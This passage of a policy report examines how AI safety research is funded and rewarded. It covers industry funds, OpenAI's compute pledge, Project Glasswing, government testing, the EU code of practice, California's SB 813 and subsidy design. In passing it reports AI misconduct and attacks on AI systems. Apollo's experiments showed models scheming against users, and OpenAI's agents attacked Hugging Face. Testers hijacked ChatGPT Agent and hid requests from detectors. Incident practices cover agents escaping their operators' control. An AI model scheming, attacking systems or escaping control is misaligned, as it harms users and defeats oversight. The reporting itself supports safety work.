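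At most $2.8 million of the fund is left, before running costs. The fund totals $12 million, according to the annual report, and the two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. As of September 2026, the Forum's list of announcements had no entry about the fund since December 2025. The companies do not appear to have announced any new money in the three years since the launch, although their revenues and computing budgets grew greatly.

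### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund pays for alignment research and for work on keeping control of AI systems that misbehave. It began with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

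| Type of partner | At the launch or soon after | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and private funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

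OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The institute's announcement gives no figure for any other company's contribution. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would supply computing, and the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was on offer. If the £15 million launch figure included those credits, up to a third of it was not cash.

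The partners share an application process more than they pool their money. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, paid for two of the chosen projects through its own safety programme, according to the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026). Donors can therefore have a say in where their money goes, which probably made it easier to bring in so many partners.

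Researchers first sent in a short proposal. The institute judged whether each was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, and the published timetable allowed one week for shortlisting. The institute then gave each of the 101 shortlisted applicants an expert to help improve the proposal over about four weeks. A panel that didn't include those experts assessed the improved proposals, and 60 were chosen.

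Successful teams normally get paid monthly in arrears, after reporting progress against agreed milestones, and must submit a final evaluation. A team that misses its milestones may not get paid. These terms are much stricter than any the donors accepted for themselves, since a developer can stop donating without losing anything.

The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover an unusual mix of subjects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that checks claims without pursuing goals of its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives might control AI systems, including rules about what a system may remember. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

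The AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, its website *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, so the first round is still the latest. The institute gave no reason there for the change, but still expected to offer other academic grants. The coalition had no obligation to hold another round.

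### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to alignment research was far more ambitious than either fund. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published that July, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. It also set up a new alignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, though many people remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had promised alignment 20 units in total, however much it bought later. If the company used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, it would use 2,000 units over the four years, and alignment's 20 units would be 1% of the total. Tripling is realistic, since OpenAI's finance chief later reported roughly that rate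 of growth for 2023 to 2025.

The promise also had no yearly schedule, so the company could leave most of the spending until the end. The company never published the number of chips or hours involved, so no outsider could have audited the promise, even with access to the team's accounts.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI broke up the team, less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's public statements.

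Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". After US senators asked that summer whether the company would honour its promise, Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The new wording could mean much more computing, because the total is no longer limited to what the company had secured by 2023. But it would also cover far more kinds of work, including filters that stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, which aren't research on controlling superintelligent systems.

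OpenAI has published no accounts that would show whether it kept either version of its pledge, and the original four-year period doesn't end until July 2027. Still, there is strong evidence that the team set up to use the computing asked for it and didn't get it, and that OpenAI faced few consequences beyond bad publicity for ending the team.

The company has made other financial promises since. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment research, with support from Schmidt. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from risks created by AI, without saying how much each would receive or setting a deadline. The £5.6 million for the Alignment Project followed in February 2026. The grants are the easiest of these promises to check, because an outside organisation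 would notice if its money didn't arrive, whereas an internal team that is owed computing is part of the company that owes it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

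The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

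Only partners had access to the model, which was not for sale elsewhere, and they could use it only for defensive security work. Outsiders could share in the results more easily because the patches are public. Anyone who installs a corrected version of a browser, for example, is safer whether or not they took part. This avoids some of the tension between rewarding partners and protecting everyone else.

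Glasswing only partly fits the definition of safety investment. It protects other companies' software from AI-assisted attacks but does little to make AI models safer. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to take part, since partners that built their security work around the model would have to pay for it once their credits ran out. Some of the $100 million in credits might therefore be better described as a free trial, though that doesn't make the work less useful.

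### Cash, credits and promises

Announcements often combine different kinds of support. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic promised mathematicians $5 million of "funding, compute, and Claude access" through the Simons Foundation, without a breakdown of the three, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore* (2026). That programme isn't about safety, but a safety grant reported this way would be just as hard to value.

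| Arrangement | Cash | Computing or model access | Promised but not delivered or verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | About $9.2 million in grants | None announced | The remainder, at most $2.8 million |
| Alignment Project | Part of the £27 million | Up to £5 million in cloud credits, plus Anthropic's contribution | A second round in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI's 20% | None | No verified amount | A fifth of the computing secured by July 2023 |
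| Project Glasswing | $4 million in donations | Up to $100 million in usage credits | Any credits that partners don't use |

Credits can be valued in at least three ways. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a user sends and $125 per million that the model produces. If running the model costs Anthropic half of what it charges, credits with a list price of $100 million cost it $50 million. But if computing is so scarce that Anthropic has to turn away paying customers to honour the credits, it loses up to $100 million in sales. The higher figure isn't absurd, given the shortage Anthropic expects. The credits may be worth less than either amount to a partner that would have bought only a tenth as much with its own money.

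For research, credits can still be better than cash. Academic teams often can't afford enough computing, and they can't buy access to unreleased models. Credits are also harder to spend on something unrelated. But they tie researchers to the donor's products and can't be used to pay salaries.

The amounts are tiny compared with what the industry spends on data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. The AI Safety Fund's original $10 million is about 0.0014% of that, and the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution) is about 0.005%.

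This comparison shows the relative size of the sums, but not whether the safety funding is enough. Most capital spending pays for equipment to serve customers, and a safety test needn't cost as much as a data centre. A few million dollars can pay for a lot of good research if there are researchers available with useful work to do. The four companies also don't include Anthropic or OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't measure how generous the donors were.

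The number of good proposals left unfunded is a better guide to whether a fund is too small. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Funding them all at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost another £18 million. Some of the 41 presumably deserved rejection, but the project could probably have spent considerably more on useful research.

### Whether the money led to extra research

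The late donations to the Alignment Project probably increased outside research. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. OpenAI said its contribution would only increase the number of approved teams that could get support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. If so, its £5.6 million paid for about 12 of the 60 projects.

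Some of those teams might have found money elsewhere. The clearest example is LawZero, which secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A grant of at most £1 million can't have mattered much to LawZero after that, although it may have been more useful before the larger sum arrived. A theoretical physicist who had never worked on AI safety would have had fewer alternatives, so grants that draw people in from other fields probably fund more work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

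A funder can ask applicants directly whether their research depends on the grant. The AI Security Institute runs a separate Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, which asked applicants for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five published criteria include no such test. Applicants have a reason to claim that they need the money, so the institute could get better evidence by asking the 41 teams that narrowly missed out what they did instead. If most of them carried out the same research with other funding, the grants achieved less than the list of projects suggests.

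It is much harder to tell whether donating changes what a developer spends internally. Suppose a company gives $5 million to an outside fund. If the money comes from its advertising budget, total safety spending rises by $5 million. If it comes from the company's own safety team, the total stays the same and the work moves outside the company. The total also stays the same if the company would otherwise have given the money to another safety charity.

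In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company's support for the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work". This suggests the donation added to OpenAI's internal spending rather than replacing it, but OpenAI has not published internal budgets from before and after the donation. Even if it had, the effect might be too small to see. OpenAI gave about $7.5 million, while Anthropic's safety computing alone seems to have cost very roughly $390 million in the first half of 2026.

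The work that grants produce may affect developers' internal work more than the cost of the grants does. Like the common test suite in the Sematech comparison, SecureBio's virology test may have saved developers from building similar ones. But a test can also lead developers to spend more. If an outside test shows that a model knows more about viruses than most virologists, the model's developer has to consider paying for new safeguards, which could cost far more than the test.

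The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules may also encourage donations slightly. They require applicants to show that they support safety research, and a donation would be a simple way to do so. The published criteria don't mention a minimum sum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, after the AI Safety Fund began, and aren't among its listed donors, so membership evidently didn't require giving to that fund.

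### Donors' influence over the research

Companies that pay for safety research have an interest in what it finds. Even if they don't interfere with individual grants, they can influence which questions researchers ask.

The AI Safety Fund has become formally less independent. Meridian was a separate organisation, whereas the Frontier Model Forum depends on its members' fees and has a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission*. In 2025 the board consisted of one employee each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers who apply for the remaining money will therefore be applying to an organisation accountable to the companies whose models they want to test.

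Under Meridian, the fund had a conflict-of-interest policy and told applicants that criticising the donors wouldn't disqualify them. Its later choices give some reason to believe this. A fund set up to protect its donors' reputations would probably not have given Apollo Research a grant, as this one did in its second round. In December 2024, Apollo had published experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google schemed against their users' instructions.

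Influence over the research agenda is easier to see. When the four companies founded the Forum, they gave it the job of "identifying the most important open research questions on AI safety", according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Their list included how models work internally and how to supervise systems that are hard for people to check. The fund then concentrated on a narrower area, testing what models can do. It paid only for research on deployed versions of the most capable models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

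That rule is practical because independent researchers can rarely access a model before its release, but it excludes models that developers use internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them. All four subjects in the second round were also technical. A political scientist who wanted to study whether competition leads developers to shorten their safety tests would have found no obvious place to apply. There is no evidence that a donor asked for this, and a small fund has to specialise. Companies may find it natural to pay for research that helps them run their existing safety processes.

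The Alignment Project spreads influence more widely because no company provides most of the money and a public body runs the selection. But its advisory board includes people with ties to developers. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Kolter was already an adviser when the project began in July 2025, months before OpenAI contributed, so he didn't get the position in return for the donation. Experts with no connection to a developer are hard to find in this field, but a fund could ask advisers to stay out of decisions that affect their employer and publish a record of each time they do.

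Donors that give computing or access to models have more direct control than those that give cash. With Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview and for what. A researcher who has already received cash can publish a result that embarrasses the donor and keep the money, but one who needs the donor's model for the next experiment may hesitate to publish.

Philanthropic money isn't entirely separate from the industry either. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. If donors' wealth consists largely of shares in AI companies, the money available to check those companies will rise and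 fall with their share prices. A scandal serious enough to require more scrutiny could therefore leave donors with less to give, even if they sincerely want that scrutiny to be tough.

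## What governments offer developers who take part

Governments can offer AI developers some things that companies and charities can't, such as classified knowledge about weapons, simpler dealings with a regulator and protection in court. Three voluntary arrangements offer such rewards. The American and British governments test developers' models at public expense. The European Union makes it easier for companies that sign a code of practice to show they obey its AI law. California plans to approve outside auditors, whose work a company can cite in its defence if it is sued. The testing has the best evidence of results, because two developers have described safeguards they improved after government testers broke them. There is little evidence that any of the three has raised total safety spending.

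### Testing by the American and British governments

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, test their models. The office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic also work voluntarily with the UK AI Security Institute.

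Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave the institute's "wide expertise" as the company's reason for joining. The article also notes that California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI, so Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

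OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe the exchange.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it gave the testers | Unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal rules on biological misuse, the reasoning of its monitoring models | Unreleased safeguards, models with full, partial or no protection, design documents, live scores from its detectors |
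| What they found | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and more than a dozen weaknesses in its biological safeguards | Several ways to hide harmful requests from its detectors |
| What it changed | Fixed the two flaws within one business day, retrained some detectors and corrected product settings | Fixed individual weaknesses and redesigned the safeguards' structure after one attack |

The clearest example is ChatGPT Agent, an AI system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two flaws in it that they at first thought attackers couldn't exploit. They then combined the flaws with a method of tricking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites.

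This is better evidence of additionality than anything from the public pledges, because each step from the test to the repair is visible. But it still comes mainly from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentioned "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' two posts. OpenAI might also have found some of the weaknesses without government help, since its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. This objection is weaker for the ChatGPT Agent attack, because a less persistent team might have stopped when the flaws looked harmless.

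The repairs probably made OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety spending more effective without increasing it much, since a one-day fix can't have been expensive. Government testing could save developers money if they would otherwise have hired private testers for the same work.

However, governments have some knowledge that developers cannot get from private companies. For example, Anthropic developed a detector for nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A private testing company could not legally have offered the same knowledge of weapons. Anthropic used the detector on conversations with Claude and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build their own.

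### What can go wrong with voluntary testing

Developers can withhold a model whenever they like. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before release.

CAISI, the American testing center, has problems too. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the government could soften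 findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring more money and influence.

Secrecy reduces the value of taking part, because a developer gets little public credit for passing a test if nobody can read the result. It also makes promises impossible to check. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced models can hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the government had not released the text. Without it, outsiders can't tell what a participating developer has agreed to do.

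CAISI still publishes some advice. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. They include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are helpful, but any developer can use them without joining anything, so they give no one a reason to sign an agreement.

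### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary arrangement is based on a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, to document their models, summarise their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

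The EU's code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. They are expected to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model's risks before release, and generally get an outside evaluation.

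The Commission's first list of roughly 25 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach, so it must show in some other way that it meets the law's other requirements. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

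Signatories can prove compliance more simply. The Commission said it would focus on whether they follow the code, while a company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own methods satisfy the law and may receive more requests for information. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't make a company immune or create a legal presumption that it has complied.

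This reward became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Until then it couldn't fine anyone, so the possibility of a smaller fine had no value. It had also promised to work with signatories that hadn't carried out every commitment in the first year. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

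The code's effect on safety is hard to separate from the law's. Meta must assess and reduce serious risks from its most powerful models even though it didn't sign the code, and several signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed. The best evidence would come from comparing the risk reports that Meta and the signatories send to the Commission. If Meta's were just as thorough, most of the effect would be due to the law. The Commission receives those reports in confidence, so it would have to make the comparison itself or publish enough for others to do so.

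### What remained of SB 813

California's SB 813 originally offered near-immunity from lawsuits, but almost none of that protection remained when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who would assess AI systems | What a company would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private organisations chosen by the attorney general | A complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless it had acted intentionally |
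| May 2025 | Similar private organisations | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could challenge with evidence |
| June 2026 | Auditors using standards from a new state commission | No special protection, but no liability solely for missing a standard |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Auditors, some of them approved by a state agency | The same, and courts must treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive |

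The March version appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the May version appears in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the proposed commission, which legislators removed in August.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes outside verification voluntary, so no company has to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the state has until January 2028 to write its criteria for approving auditors, so companies may have to wait a year or more before they can hire an approved one.

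The remaining legal benefit is small. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. The new law mainly makes it harder for a judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant. That evidence could also hurt a company that ignored a serious problem its auditor had found.

Companies may still feel pressure to buy audits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned that they might do so "defensively". It wanted the law to bar findings of negligence based solely on the lack of an audit. The enacted text bars liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, which is not quite the same. An injured person's lawyer could still try telling a jury that the defendant's competitors had hired auditors and the defendant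 hadn't.

These audits might add little safety work. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law", which companies should have anyway. Approved auditors must also be able to assess a system's risks, so they could examine more than those controls if a company asked.

### Does legal protection buy safety or paperwork?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, presented the original idea as an exchange in which a company would meet a higher standard of care than the law requires in an area such as children's safety, and would get protection from some lawsuits in return (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The protection would cost the state little money, and only certified companies would get it. It would also make the law more predictable for developers, who don't know how much care a court will expect of them. Academics who supported the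 bill added that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a legislature. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee argued against limiting liability for certified AI products. A company that can't lose a lawsuit has less reason to look for new dangers after it gets its certificate. A business using a certified product might even avoid investigating problems, because only intentional harm would expose it to claims. Certifiers would compete for customers, which could tempt them to lower their standards. The committee gave the example of a company that notices safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer.

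Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident for which a court would make it pay $500 million, an expected cost of $10 million. A safeguard that costs $4 million would halve that chance. The developer buys it because it cuts the expected cost of an accident by $5 million, which brings the developer's total expected cost, including the safeguard, to $9 million.

The state now offers full immunity to certified developers, and a certificate costs $3 million. If the certifier checks only paperwork, the developer gets the certificate and drops the safeguard, so it pays $3 million in total and the chance of an accident goes back up to 2%. If the certifier requires the safeguard, the developer pays $7 million and is still better off than before. The certifier could require up to $6 million of safeguards before the developer would rather risk liability in court.

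Immunity can lead to more safety work than the threat of lawsuits does, but only if the certifier knows which safeguards matter and insists on them. Whether or not it does, people harmed in the remaining accidents would get nothing. Nobody yet has a reliable standard for certifying frontier AI, which is a strong reason not to give certified developers immunity from victims' claims. A presumption in developers' favor that victims can rebut is less risky, but developers would find it less attractive.

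Because the enacted law offers only a weak reward, it avoids most of this danger but may attract few frontier developers. In 2026, Illinois's legislature passed a bill that would make yearly audits mandatory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, which suggests that at least some developers will accept audits without legal protection in return.

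### Tax credits and government purchases

Governments could also pay developers through the tax system. The United States already gives a tax credit for research, and Congress could create a more generous one for safety research. A company with good accountants would know how to claim it, and officials wouldn't have to choose between projects. But a credit is worth little to a developer that owes no tax, unless the government pays it out in cash.

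The main problem with a tax credit is that companies can relabel other expenses as research to qualify for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a Chinese scheme that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. AI developers could probably relabel other work as safety research even more easily.

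Government purchasing preferences are easier to tie to results. An agency could prefer models that had passed a particular security test and check the result before signing a contract. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of buyers, including government purchasing officers, might be enough reward for certification without any immunity. If a purchasing preference brought a developer $200 million in extra sales at a 30% profit margin, it would spend up to $60 million to qualify.

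American developers seem to want government customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its chatbot to US federal agencies for $1, presumably because they expected other benefits later. But a procurement preference affects only developers that want to sell to the government, and usually only the products they sell. A developer could meet every condition while running a more capable and less secure model internally. Strict conditions could also exclude smaller suppliers that can't afford the tests.

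### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Cheaper computing might be the most attractive reward, since even Anthropic expects a shortage of computing power. It could also be the most dangerous, because developers use the same chips to make models safer and to make them more capable.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers compete to build a powerful and potentially dangerous technology. Each decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. More performance improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals, and more safety makes a disaster less likely. They calculate which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no developer could do better by changing only its own.

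When developers are identical, subsidizing computing makes a disaster less likely if more computing improves safety faster than performance. If performance improves faster, the subsidy makes a disaster more likely, and a higher price for computing would make everyone safer.

To see why, suppose every developer doubles its computing and keeps the share used for safety the same, so safety computing also doubles. The extra safety work makes protection 1.4 times as strong, but the more capable models are 1.6 times as dangerous. Protection relative to danger falls to 1.4/1.6, or about 88% of its earlier level. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier AI, but they show how safety can fall while investment in it rises.

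A large enough subsidy for only one developer can make the probability of disaster as low as the government likes, because a developer that is far ahead no longer needs to neglect safety to win. Subsidising the developer that uses computing most productively is often safer than subsidising its rivals. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals also usually reduces the risk. But helping one that is only slightly more productive or slightly more worried can increase the risk, probably because the subsidy keeps the race close.

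These results support giving one company an enormous advantage rather than offering every member of a partnership the same discount. That would create other dangers, such as a private monopoly over a very powerful technology. The model also assumes that the government knows which developer is the most productive or the most careful. The researchers found these patterns by calculating many numerical cases, so they may not hold under every set of assumptions.

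A government could give developers computing that they may use only for safety research, but the restriction may not increase the amount of safety research they do. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 6 for safety and 94 for capability research. The government gives it 5 more units for safety only. The developer can use those 5 and 1 of its own for safety, and move 5 of its own units to capability research. Safety still gets 6 units, while capability research rises from 94 to 99. The restriction forces an increase in safety work only if the gift is larger than the 6 units the developer was already using for safety.

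### Paying only for additional safety work

Governments could reward only spending above a baseline, to avoid paying for safety work that developers would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety, and a 20% credit would lead it to spend $110 million. A credit on all its safety spending would cost the government $22 million, or $2.20 for each additional dollar of safety work. A credit on only the spending above $100 million would cost $2 million, or 20 cents per additional dollar.

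The choice of baseline can undo this advantage. In 1981 the United States introduced a 25% credit on research spending above a company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned the company 25 cents, but it also raised the average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cost the company about 25 cents in later credits. For many companies the only gain was getting the money early. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a baseline that depended largely on spending in the mid-1980s.

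A credit for safety spending above a fixed sum would not work for AI, because developers' budgets grow too fast. A developer that spends 6% of a $1 billion research budget on safety spends $60 million. If it doubles its research budget the next year and keeps safety at 6%, its safety spending rises to $120 million. A 20% credit on the increase would pay it $12 million for work it had planned anyway.

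A better baseline would be 6% of whatever the developer spends on research. The developer would then get nothing for reaching $120 million and $6 million for reaching $150 million. Like any baseline, the 6% should come from audited figures for the years before the announcement.

Paying developers only for increases in their safety spending will seem unfair to careful developers. A company that already spends 10% on safety gets nothing for continuing, while one that starts at 2% gets money for rising to 5%. If the government instead paid every company for spending above 5%, the first company would be paid for work it was already doing and the second would get nothing. A government that wants additional safety work has to accept the unfairness or reward past effort in some cheaper way, such as public recognition.

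Competitive bidding can also lead a government to pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. If a research contract goes to the lowest bidder, a developer that already planned the work can bid almost nothing and win, so the contract produces no additional research. The government could instead ask for work that has little commercial value to any developer, such as adapting a safeguard so that competitors can use it, and pay once the competitors have it working on their own models.

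## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set common rules for testing models, reporting incidents and choosing auditors, which would make it AI's closest equivalent to INPO, the nuclear industry's institute. As of early December 2026, SAFA does not appear to have opened. Nobody has publicly proposed what members should pay or how much they should spend on safety, so there is little reason yet to expect a large increase in safety spending.

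### From Hassabis's proposal to the current plan

According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the idea comes from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI work until August 2026 and still chairs Google DeepMind. In July 2026, he proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

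Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Several rival executives praised the proposal, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio was less satisfied and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like an FAA for AI, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

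The federal version then stalled. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The current plan therefore lacks federal supervision and a route to compulsory testing, the two features that would have given Hassabis's version its force.

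The Information broke the story of SAFA in September with *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites people familiar with the plan who hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Google and Anthropic on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since then, though at least one news aggregator has described SAFA as already launched.

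### How the brokers' regulator works

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund this work through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

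The main difference is that federal law, with few exceptions, requires firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do that business, so brokers have to accept its fees and inspections even if they resent them. But an AI developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling the same models.

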